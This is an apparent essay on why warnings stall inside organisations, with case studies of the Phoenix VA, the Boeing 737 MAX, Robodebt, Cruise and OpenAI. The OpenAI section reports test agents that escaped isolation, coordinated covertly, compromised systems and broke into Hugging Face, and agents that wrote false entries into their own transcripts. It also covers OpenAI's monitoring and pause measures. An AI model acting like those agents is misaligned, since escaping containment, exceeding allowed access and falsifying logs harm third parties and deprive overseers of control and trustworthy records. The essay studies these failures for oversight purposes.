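Nokia's top managers could say that nobody had told them, but in Phoenix several warnings got through. The regional office reported in January 2012 that the hospital was breaking the scheduling rules, and reviewers found similar problems in May 2013. That July an analyst wrote in an email that it was unfair to celebrate while veterans waited 6 to 20 weeks just for somebody to create their appointment, and colleagues forwarded the email to Helman. An ethics panel then recommended publishing the number of people on the waiting list alongside the good news, but the hospital did not do so at the time because it was still introducing the list. In her self-assessment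 for the year, Helman claimed "tremendous improvement" in access.

Officials in Washington had also weakened a safeguard. Hospital directors were supposed to certify every year that their staff followed the scheduling rules. In 2013 many of them resisted because they worried that the inspector general might later find their statements inaccurate. The department waived the requirement and let them fill in a checklist instead. The prospect of trouble over a false statement had led these directors to resist certifying their figures rather than check them.

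The scandal broke when two Phoenix doctors, Samuel Foote, who had retired, and Katherine Mitchell, complained to people outside the hospital, and a congressional committee held a hearing in April 2014. Eric Shinseki, the head of the department, resigned two days after the interim report, according to HMP Global Learning Network. His acting successor then removed the 14-day goal from employees' performance contracts.

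### What the clerks risked

The rewards for top managers were modest. Helman received a raise of $2,549 and an award of $8,495, but the department later took both back. In its report on a criminal investigation it ran with the FBI, the VA Office of Inspector General (2017) calculated that the access goals made up only about 10% of her rating in 2012 and 8% in 2013. Some managers missed a goal and still got a favourable review because access had improved a little.

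The investigators identified 13 schedulers who had knowingly altered desired dates, and all 13 said supervisors had told them to. The schedulers named six supervisors. One had died, and the other five denied intentionally giving improper instructions.

In the investigators' summaries of these 13 interviews, three schedulers said they expected to be disciplined if they refused. A fourth had heard that her name was on a "hit list" of people with long waiting times. The others mostly described following an instruction. One man who later stopped changing the dates got only a verbal warning from his manager. The summaries are short and may leave out other mentions of fear, but they suggest that obedience explains at least as much here as fear does. When a boss asks for the false figure, the clerk also has little reason to expect a penalty for lying.

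Some of the clerks and supervisors were probably just confused. One supervisor thought that turning down several earlier slots meant a patient had chosen a new desired date. She said she wanted long waits recorded when no slots were free, because they would help the clinics get more resources. Only about 53% of primary care schedulers had completed the required training. The hospital also lost around 23 clerks in autumn 2013, and for about a month nobody worked on the waiting list. A computer fault kept 1,046 waiting-list entries out of the national database for almost a year, and the technicians who found it thought sabotage unlikely.

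Investigators searched about a million emails and files and 365 boxes of paper, and reported no findings of intentional misconduct from them, which left the question of intent unsettled. Twenty-six current and former staff had complained to the VA Office of Inspector General about bullying, reprisals, fear for their jobs and other problems. The office could not substantiate the complaints because most of the evidence was anecdotal and second-hand. However, one nurse had emailed Helman that she was resigning and had faced harassment after reporting the mistreatment of patients.

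In a recording from April 2012, Helman tells supervisors to report anything unethical, and the inspectors note that she recalled staff at another hospital keeping quiet because they feared for their jobs. This one speech evidently influenced staff less than the posters and the daily lists did.

### One in eight schedulers

To find out whether Phoenix was an exception, the Department of Veterans Affairs had auditors visit 731 hospitals and clinics in May and June 2014 and interview more than 3,772 staff. Thirteen percent of the scheduling staff said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. At least one person said so at 76% of the facilities.

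The two numbers are compatible, although the second sounds much worse. If auditors had interviewed ten schedulers at every facility, and each had a 13% chance of saying yes, about 75% of facilities would have had at least one yes. So the practice was widespread, even though most schedulers at most facilities did not report it.

The 13% is the share of schedulers who felt they had received instruction to enter a different date, according to the question printed by KGOU (2014). Associated Press described them as having instructions to "falsify" dates, but entering a different date can be legitimate, since a doctor may decide when a patient should return. The auditors did not separate such cases from misconduct or misunderstanding. The real share could also be higher, because the department was auditing itself and some schedulers may not have trusted the promise of anonymity. Schedulers at 90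 clinics did say that the purpose of entering different dates was to improve performance measures.

The auditors concluded that there were too few appointments to meet the 14-day goal, and they called the decision to set that goal a failure of leadership. If they were right, clerks who recorded waits honestly would have produced accurate figures but not many more appointments.

### Boeing's employees who worked for the regulator

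The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to do part of the checking of new aircraft on its behalf. These employees represent the regulator, but the manufacturer pays them. Their position is similar to that of the Gujarat auditors before the reform, except that they also have a career inside the company they check.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked for the Boeing 737 MAX. After Airbus announced a more efficient rival, Boeing decided to modify its old 737 instead of designing a new plane. This was quicker and was expected to save airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019,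 wrong sensor data triggered MCAS, the pilots could not overcome it, and two planes crashed, killing 346 people.

A US House committee investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if MAX pilots needed simulator training. This gave Boeing a strong reason to make the MCAS software seem minor. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee he had not known that MCAS depended on one sensor.

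The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They answered two years before the first crash, so hindsight cannot have shaped their responses. However, the survey covered pressure in general, so it doesn't show whether the people who knew about the simulator test kept quiet out of fear, didn't think it was important, or assumed that someone else would pass it on.

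Other concerns did reach the regulator, but Barkett and colleagues report that FAA managers overruled their own engineers, who had objected during the certification. They attribute the case mainly to the normalization of deviance, in which people get used to breaking a safety norm because nothing bad has happened yet. These people sincerely believe the product is safe, so they would report nothing new even if they were promised they wouldn't be punished.

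Boeing later changed who manages these employees. In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had requested concluded that the new arrangement made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these representatives to approve a 737 MAX in time for delivery, although the representative had found that it did not meet the standards. The pressure had evidently continued, but this representative had still made an honest judgement.

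### Fear on paper and fear in hindsight

The three inquiries support the existence of fear in quite different ways.

| Case | Recorded before the failure became public | Learned afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nokia | Private notes, a consultant's report and a press article that mention fear or a lack of courage | Many managers said that fear had silenced them |
| Phoenix | Emails and posters that pushed the goals, and a nurse's complaint of harassment | Three of 13 schedulers mentioned expected discipline, and the supervisors denied giving improper orders |
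| Boeing | A survey in which 29% worried about reporting pressure | Investigators found that facts had not reached the FAA, but had to infer the motive |

Of the three cases, Boeing has the best evidence of fear recorded before the failure, but the weakest evidence that fear kept anyone from raising a particular problem. That second kind of evidence is strong at Nokia, where people described the moment they decided not to speak, though they did so years later, to researchers studying the company's fall. In Phoenix, records were certainly falsified, but the evidence about fear is thin and disputed.

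What people admit also depends on who is asking. Vuori and Huy promised anonymity, and nobody lost anything by confessing to them. The Phoenix schedulers often spoke to criminal investigators, sometimes with the FBI in the room. Whatever really happened, a clerk in that position has reason to say that a supervisor gave the order, and the supervisor has reason to deny it.

Inquiries are most useful for explaining how a false report came about. An outside statistician could have noticed that many waits in Phoenix were exactly zero days, but probably wouldn't have guessed that some requests were in a desk drawer. Nokia's sales figures would not have shown that a software unit was hiding its delay and waiting for another unit to admit one first. An organisation can look for such practices in its own reporting without first establishing how common they are elsewhere.

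### The frightened organisations that nobody investigated

Case studies are much worse at showing that fear leads to failure. Researchers conducted 76 interviews about Nokia's decline because its phones lost to the iPhone. Barkett and colleagues, who chose their cases because they were well documented, say that such cases show how these processes work but not how often they end badly.

If 60% of large organisations had frightened middle managers and fear had nothing to do with failure, an investigator who picked three failed organisations at random would still find fear in all three about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The figure would be higher if people who had lived through a failure were more likely to remember being afraid. To learn whether fear makes false reports more likely, we would need to know how many equally frightened organisations got honest reports and how many relaxed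 ones did not, but nobody has counted either group.

Vuori and Huy mention one possible example of the missing kind, Apple under Steve Jobs. Jobs was notorious for frightening his staff and was himself very worried about competitors. But he worked closely enough on the iPhone to see what was finished, and spent part of every day for six months refining its display. Vuori and Huy think his managers could not have misled him about the technology, however scared they were. They base this on published accounts, not interviews at Apple. If they are right, fear does less damage when the person at the top can check the product directly, which is easier with a phone's display than with a rare fault in an aircraft's software.

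## Inquiries into automated systems: Robodebt, Cruise and OpenAI

Automated systems can make a rare fault easier to see, because they often record what they do. A robotaxi's cameras film its accidents, and an AI company can store every step its models take. Somebody still has to look at the record, understand it and tell the people who can stop the system. The Australian welfare scheme Robodebt, the San Francisco robotaxi company Cruise and OpenAI all had serious problems that some people knew about well before anyone stopped the systems involved.

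### The advice a minister did not ask for

In 2015 the Australian government introduced an automated scheme, usually called Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments from people whose incomes seemed higher than they had reported. The scheme relied on income averaging and compared reported incomes with tax office data. Averages can mislead. For example, someone who earns $26,000 in six months of work and then spends six months on benefits averages $500 a week over the year, and so seems to have been earning while on benefits.

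The government wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019, and a year later the government agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement with the victims. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, then heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) says the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, criticised "dishonesty and collusion" behind the scheme and referred some people for civil or criminal action in a sealed chapter.

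In the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government said that ministers had dismissed or ignored concerns that victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts had raised repeatedly for almost five years. The statement came from the ministers' political opponents, who had since won power, so the commission's own findings are better evidence. The inquiry heard that officials had also ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

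The commission thought Christian Porter, a former minister responsible for the scheme, should at least have told his department to show him any advice it had on the scheme's legal basis, according to a passage in the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. AAP reported that Porter said he had acted in good faith on the advice he received. Both could be true, since a department can hold advice that its minister never sees. A simple remedy would be to attach the full legal advice to every proposal for such a scheme, so that the minister receives it without anyone having to ask.

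The commission's finding about a later minister, Stuart Robert, is harsher. It concluded that he had defended the accuracy of the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right". The Goulburn Post reports that Renee Leon, the former head of his department, testified that he had at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme. Robert replied that he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme down. If the commission is right, the minister gave the public a false picture, and more honesty from officials would not have prevented it.

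It is harder to say why officials below the ministers let the legal questions drop. Coade (2023), in *Government’s ‘anti-welfare’ robodebt scheme rooted in wicked issues over frank advice*, linked the scheme to problems with frank advice, meaning advice that ministers would rather not hear. An official might hold back such advice out of fear, out of ambition, or because the minister seems to have decided already. The findings that politicians and the press quoted mostly concern ministers, so they don't show which motive mattered most. Dishonesty and collusion don't require fear either. In Tirole's model, the engineer hides the faulty parts in return for favours from the worker.

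### Twenty feet under a driverless car

At about 9:30 pm on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The car ran over her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classed the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived.

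Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had known and what they had told regulators. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's report in January 2024.

News moved up the hierarchy quickly inside Cruise. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and his pictures were in the incident database by 2:23 am. The car's full 45-second video was ready at 2:14 am, but the company's system did not notify anyone until 6:28 am, when it finished processing the rest of the car's data. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath. He posted this at 3:45 am in a chat channel with 77 colleagues.

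During a crisis meeting at 6 am, an engineer messaged Wood to make sure somebody would raise the point. At 6:25 am the chief operating officer passed it on to six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt. So the leaders knew within nine hours of the accident, and the messages contain no sign that engineers were afraid to tell them. However, Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation could not establish what Cruise's remote assistance staff, who monitored the cars from Arizona, saw that evening.

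The news spread less well between departments. The vice-president who briefed the mayor's office said she had not known about the dragging, although she is on the attendance list for the 6 am meeting. The chief legal officer said he went into a late-morning meeting with a regulator without knowing about the dragging.

Raising a concern with Cruise's leaders did not guarantee action either. At 12:40 pm, safety and engineering staff asked them whether Cruise should take its cars off the road until it could fix the problem. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify this, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". More than three weeks later, Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere and then recalled 950 vehicles.

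### What Cruise told the press and the regulators

Early news reports had blamed Cruise's car and left out the other driver. Cruise's leaders became preoccupied with correcting this, and one vice-president wrote that the company was "under siege". At 6:45 am they discussed adding the dragging to their public statement and decided against it. Communications staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to "a complete stop" immediately after hitting the woman. They also showed reporters a video that ended before the dragging. This is the clearest misreporting in the case, because people who knew the facts chose not to correct a false statement.

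Staff planned to be more open with regulators by showing the full video, letting it "speak for itself" and answering any questions. Before meeting the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, they prepared an answer about the car's second movement, described in the notes as the "biggest issue candidly". But they planned to give it only if asked.

| Briefing on 3 October | What happened |
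| --- | --- |
| Mayor's office, morning | The video had connection problems. The mayor's adviser reportedly noticed that the car moved again, but did not ask about dragging. |
| NHTSA, 10:30 am | The video kept cutting out, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent the full video at 1:40 pm. |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), 11:30 am | Nobody mentioned the dragging. The two sides disagree about which video Cruise showed. Cruise uploaded the full video on 13 October. |
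| California Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 pm, by phone | Cruise's employee did not mention the dragging. He says he offered to show the video, which the official denies. The commission got it on 19 October. |
| City transport, police and fire officials, 3:30 pm | The video played properly several times. Officials asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise said yes. |

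A company lawyer noticed that the video for NHTSA had cut out before the car started moving again, and expected the agency to have questions. Other employees gave the investigators a secondhand account that a colleague had been relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. Nobody contacted either agency that day to explain what the agency had missed.

The DMV eventually heard about the dragging from another government agency. The overlapping regulators happened to work like the duplicate channels that Downs recommended. A company that wants to hide a fault has to give all of them a consistent account.

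### The written reports

NHTSA requires companies to report such a crash within a day and again after 10 and 30 days, and to describe what happened before, during and after it. Cruise gave the job mainly to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging when he wrote the first report. He sent the draft to two company lawyers who had attended that morning's meeting with NHTSA. Nobody discussed adding the dragging, and the report left it out. The lawyers later argued that the report was only meant to notify the agency that a crash had occurred.

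The 10-day report went wrong for a different reason. The paralegal asked colleagues in a chat whether there were any updates on the incident, especially on the pedestrian's condition. One of them answered, "Unfortunately no." He meant that he had no news of her condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions and reported to NHTSA that there were no updates. Under Cruise's rules, the paralegal needed approval only to add something, so no lawyer had to check a report that nothing had changed. A better rule would require a second signature whether or not the report added anything.

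The 30-day report finally mentioned that the car had pulled the woman forward. GM had urged Cruise to include this, and the chief legal officer insisted on it, although one of the company's lawyers thought it unnecessary.

### Did Cruise mean to mislead?

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone intended to mislead regulators. The firm argued that it would have made little sense for Cruise to hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the full video to NHTSA on the same day. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, poor coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. More than 200 employees had joined the online "war room", but nobody was responsible for making sure regulators got all the facts.

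US prosecutors reached a different conclusion. In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The company agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the charge for three years if Cruise kept to the terms. KSFO reported that NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million for failing to report details of the accident.

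Neither verdict is fully independent. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and GM, and a company may admit to a charge partly to avoid a trial. Cruise also made the admission as a company, so it doesn't show who meant to mislead. For the written report, I would still give the admission more weight, because it came later and Cruise had strong reasons to resist it. For the meetings, the law firm's account fits the notes that staff took at the time. Staff did prepare to discuss the dragging, but they left the regulators to discover it themselves.

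Quinn Emanuel did not list fear of superiors among the causes. Cruise's leaders worried about journalists, critics and the company's expansion, so the pressure came from outside. The concealment inequality can still apply when a company reports to a regulator and the penalty for the fault is losing a permit. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permit because the car's behaviour had raised doubts about safety and because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging. An honest briefing would have removed only the second reason, so Cruise might have lost the permit anyway.

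### Eight weeks of signals at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment, worked together without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. It shows that staff had come across parts of the problem several times:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
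- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had compromised an internal service. They took it offline and rebuilt it with tighter controls, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.
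- On 19 July, about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face, another alert led to a wider investigation. The next day OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

OpenAI did not name the team that noticed the problem in May or state whom it told, if anyone. In a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the message board and its significance "were not apparent" to the leaders who handled the July outage. Yet responders had connected the June alert to the message board only eight days earlier. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI "knew" in late May. Although one team knew, the information apparently had not reached the people who would have had to act on it.

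The company also gave no reason for the advice on 27 June. An alert about suspicious network activity during a hacking test may have looked like a sign that the test was working as intended. In July the responders had repaired the weaknesses they knew about, so they probably thought it was safe to continue. OpenAI conceded only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is a weaker claim than Constantin's headline. A faster response might have prevented the break-in, but the agents found new ways around the July repairs within days.

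### Was anyone at OpenAI afraid to speak?

Neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions fear, and the journalists who covered them didn't blame it either. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points to inadequate monitoring. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists the missed chances without suggesting that anyone had been afraid to report them.

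OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit well into its existing categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it could take experts from several teams. On this account, each group saw part of the problem and judged it by the standards of its own job. The model mainly responsible was also never meant for release, so there was no launch date that a warning could have delayed. On present evidence, the bad news stalled because duties were unclear and people misjudged its importance.

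That evidence is thin, though. A company has reason to prefer an explanation about procedures to one about frightened or hurried staff, and OpenAI published no testimony from the people involved. OpenAI later dismissed researchers who had worked on the investigation, which may have had an effect afterwards but can't explain a silence in May.

The outside investigation could not fill the gap. According to Jackson and Ford, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofits that study AI risk, had six days to investigate. Their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and excluded the company's safeguards and the quality of its own inquiry. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that more than 7% of the agent transcripts the researchers examined contained false entries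 produced by the agents, so even raw logs may need an independent check.

### Pausing unless someone can rule out danger

In June the evaluation went on because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's August plan, automated monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI wants them to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The company now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false. OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

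OpenAI was also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, each with a severity level and a required response. It promised to specify which teams take part and who may pause an experiment, notify outsiders or allow work to resume. With such a list, the team in May would not have had to decide for itself whether a message board was important enough to report.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring already knowing how this incident happened, and the next one may look different. The pause rule could also weaken over time. If 99 out of 100 severe alerts turn out to be false, tired staff may get into the habit of clearing them quickly.

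None of these measures protects a person who reports a problem. They mostly reduce the need for anyone to speak up, which is sensible if fear was not the cause. If some staff did keep quiet because a pause would have made them unpopular, the automatic alerts would also help, but only with problems the monitors can detect.

### What a no-fault rule could have changed

The three cases contain at least eight separate failures, and few of them look like a frightened employee hiding a fault from the boss.

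| Failure | Most likely explanation | Would a no-fault rule have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt officials ignored questions about legality | Unsettled, though the commissioner found dishonesty and collusion behind the scheme | Possibly, if some were afraid |
| A Robodebt minister cited figures he knew could not be right | Concealment, according to the commission | No |
| Cruise's leaders left a false statement with the press | Concealment | No |
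| Cruise staff waited for regulators to ask about the dragging | Poor judgement and selective disclosure | Probably not |
| Cruise's first written report left out the dragging | Concealment, by the company's own admission | Probably not |
| Cruise's 10-day report stated that there were no updates | A misunderstanding that nobody checked | No |
| OpenAI's leaders did not know what a team had seen in May | Unclear duties | Only if the team held back out of fear |
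| OpenAI's evaluation continued after the June alert | Misjudged importance | No |

A no-fault rule can only influence people who know about a problem and expect to be punished for reporting it. Cruise's paralegal thought there was nothing new to report, and OpenAI's on-call staff had found the problem but thought it could wait. A promise not to punish them would not have changed either judgement. The Cruise leaders who kept quiet about the dragging knew about it, but a sensible no-fault rule excludes deliberate concealment, so it would not have covered them.

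The rule might have helped most with the Robodebt officials and the team at OpenAI in May, the two cases where the motive is least clear. To find out the motive, an inquiry would have to ask the people who first noticed the problem whom they told, what they expected to happen to them, and whether they knew it was their job to report it.

Regulators have a further difficulty, because they can't promise to overlook a dangerous fault. The DMV could hardly have let Cruise's cars keep driving to reward an honest briefing. But regulators can ask for the raw evidence, so that they depend less on what a company chooses to mention. NHTSA learned of the dragging by watching the video Cruise had sent it.

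## What employees say in surveys, including those who build and use AI

Unlike inquiries, surveys can reach organisations that have never failed publicly, but they rely on people who may be hiding something to admit it.

### Project managers, army officers and injured workers

Iacovou, Thompson and Smith (2009), in *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, surveyed 561 project managers about how they reported to executives. Projects did worse when managers had made their reports too optimistic. How much managers distorted their reports was also related to their relationship with the executive, including trust. Unlike the students in the software experiments, these managers described real projects. But the survey can't establish causation, because managers of failing projects also have more to hide.

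Wong and Gerras (2015) held discussions with US Army officers for *Lying to Ourselves*, asking how they coped with all the requirements they had to certify. Officers described signing off on training and checks that they knew had not taken place, and many didn't think of this as lying. An earlier Army study had counted 297 days of mandatory training for company commanders, who had only 256 days available for it. Any honest commander would have had to report failure every year. Shortening the list of requirements would help such a commander more than protection from punishment. Wong and Gerras didn't draw a random sample, so their study shows how officers come to sign false statements but not how many do.

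In *Accident Under-Reporting Among Employees*, Probst and Estrada (2010) asked 425 employees in five industries with above-average injury risks how many accidents they had experienced and how many they had reported. Employees left 2.48 accidents unreported for every one they reported, or about 71% of the total. The share was higher where the employer seemed to care less about safety and where supervisors enforced the rules inconsistently. People forget minor accidents, and some of the unreported ones may have been too small to matter. Still, asking for both numbers is a good method, and an AI developer could use it to learn how many model faults its staff notice but don't report.

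Middle managers may feel less safe speaking up than the people above and below them. Allwork.Space's *Middle Managers Feel The Least Safe At Work, New Global Study Finds* (2025) describes a Harvard Business Review survey of 1,160 managers on psychological safety, which is how safe people feel admitting mistakes or sharing bad news. Middle managers scored 68 out of 100, senior executives 72.7, and the middle managers' own teams about 72. Middle managers promoted within the past three years scored nearly five points lower than more experienced ones, and many said in interviews that they now had "more to lose". The gaps are small, and feeling less safe doesn't show that these managers hid problems.

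### Eighty-two percent of AI workers

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey by Movchan Agency, a publicity agency. In the survey, 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% mentioned fear of losing their shares in the company.

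The headline is about safety, but the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so the 82% would include someone who once let an exaggerated sales claim pass.

The figure also includes employees who only rarely kept such silence. Suppose an employee has had 50 concerns, with a 1 in 30 chance of keeping quiet about each. The chance of at least one silence is 1 − (29/30)⁵⁰, or 82%, and the chance of more than one is 50%, which is close to Movchan's 54%. The results would therefore fit a workforce that raises 29 out of 30 concerns as well as one that hardly ever speaks up.

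A publicity agency benefits from a number that journalists will print. The number may still be accurate, but we would need to know how the agency found its respondents before applying it to the whole industry. They may have been unusually worried, since 72% also said they would support some kind of pause in AI capability.

The reasons they gave are more useful than the percentage. Even if a company promises not to take away someone's shares, it can't promise that other companies will hire them. If fear of blacklisting is common, a no-fault rule at one developer removes only part of the risk of speaking up.

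### Three in ten employees and nine in ten executives

A larger survey covers people who use AI at work. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, commissioned it from the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Three in ten employees said they felt unsafe telling their employer about harmful or unethical behaviour by AI because they feared retaliation, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*, while 90% of executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI. The survey also found that 28% of employees had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work.

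Despite the last figure, executives may have a roughly accurate view of their staff. If 30% of the staff at every company are afraid, 70% are not, and an executive who says that employees are generally comfortable is mostly right. But the frightened 30% may include the person who has seen the fault.

The survey covered 1,200 top executives and 1,200 employees in the US, the UK, Ireland, Benelux, France and Germany between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, according to Writer's note on methods. HRreview wrongly describes the sample as British. All the employees already used generative AI, and Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes them as non-technical, so they are more like the nurse with the faulty note-writing tool than the evaluator at an AI company.

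With 1,200 randomly chosen employees, chance alone would move a figure of 30% by less than three points either way. The choice of respondents can matter far more. In Writer's survey, 94% of executives used AI for at least 30 minutes a day. In another survey, of more than 6,000 senior executives in four countries, nearly 70% used AI for less than an hour a week and 28% never used it (Fortune, 2026). Either the two groups differed or one exaggerated.

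Writer also has a product to sell, and its summary moves from employees' fears and companies' chaotic use of AI to the returns that customers supposedly get from its own platform. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* uses the project as an advertisement and includes praise from the client. The survey is reasonable evidence that a sizeable minority of AI users are afraid to report problems, but it is too weak to show whether that minority is nearer 15% or 45%. It has no data on staff at AI developers.

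### What insiders have told outside groups

Better evidence about those staff may come from a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. AIWI designed the survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the university's ethics board approved it. The questions cover what concerns people could raise, what stops them from doing so, which channels exist, and how companies evaluate concerns. AIWI was still collecting answers in June 2026.

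The design of AIWI's survey shows how hard it is to survey frightened people. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI advises them not to use a work device. But AIWI also has to keep out impostors, so it asks questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for conflicting responses. It promises to collect no metadata, yet lists monitoring "metadata on survey completion" among its checks, a contradiction that could well lead a nervous engineer to abandon the survey.

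AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that fear isn't the only problem. *Call on AI Companies*, its appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One said that even asking about the procedure felt uncomfortable. Others expected a report to achieve nothing or to make their working lives harder. These problems need different remedies, and lack of knowledge about the channels is easy to fix.

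AIWI counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists rather than with their employers. Earlier, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a government-commissioned report that had found significant worries about safety among lab staff. Neither source can show how many employees had similar concerns and told nobody.

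### Grain reports in a slide deck

Many companies now require their staff to use AI, which is a good way to test whether pressure distorts reports. The target is often a simple number and managers badly want good news, while software records part of what people actually do, which can be compared with what they report.

*The AI Great Leap Forward*, an April 2026 essay by Han-Chung Lee, argues that companies are repeating the false harvest reports of 1958. Lee, a director of machine learning at the financial firm Moody's, describes a meeting in which one team says AI cut its development time by 40%, the next claims 60%, and a third says it automated 80% of its analysts' work, although it still has the same number of people. Nobody asks how the teams measured this. The figures go to the board, which is delighted and invests more.

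Lee also says that some experts withhold knowledge when companies ask them to write it down as "skills" that AI agents can use. He says they leave out the hardest fifth, so that the skill works in a demonstration but the company still needs them. These experts are misreporting by omission because they fear for their jobs.

The comparison is partly apt, because in both cases units compete to report the highest number to a superior who wants it to be true, and nobody measures the results independently. But Lee's meeting is a composite scene, and his essay does not document a single false productivity figure. Companies also have checks that Mao's planners lacked, such as usage logs, delivery dates and customers who complain. Lee uses one of these himself when he says that engineers would be working at 300% efficiency if all the claimed gains were real, yet they still miss the same deadlines.

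### Two hundred queries a month

The best data come from a large medical device company that required about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to its AI assistant. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, found that many more people tried the assistant after the requirement took effect. But monthly query counts bunched at 200, and 31% of queries were repeated or unrelated to work.

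The company then lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, so Gong and colleagues could compare branches that had changed with others that had not. Queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries made up about 90% of the fall. The drop in other work-related queries was small and could have been chance.

If the 31% also held just before the change, then 31 of every 100 queries were padding and 69 looked genuine. After the company asked for less, there were 70 queries for every previous 100, of which about 4 were padding and 66 looked genuine. The number of genuine-looking queries barely fell, and the company's usage figures became much more accurate.

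Some of the padding was probably innocent, since people repeat a query when the first answer is bad. The count was accurate, because everyone had sent 200 queries. Replacing human reports with automatic ones can therefore produce figures that are accurate but misleading. Pollution monitors in Chinese cities made figures harder to falsify because officials couldn't easily change the air around them, whereas an employee can send a query in seconds.

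Sales staff also sold 7% more per month after the change. Sixty fewer queries at a minute each would save only an hour a month, so other effects of the change, or chance, probably also contributed to the increase.

### Leaderboards and layoffs

Technology companies had similar trouble with tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and providers charge for. Huxiu's *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026), a Chinese commentary, describes a ranking of AI activity at Amazon. Employees soon found they could climb the ranking by running pointless tasks, and it was closed. Human Resources Director's *Amazon’s failed AI token leaderboard shows risk of volume over value* (2026) treats the episode as a lesson in measuring the wrong thing.

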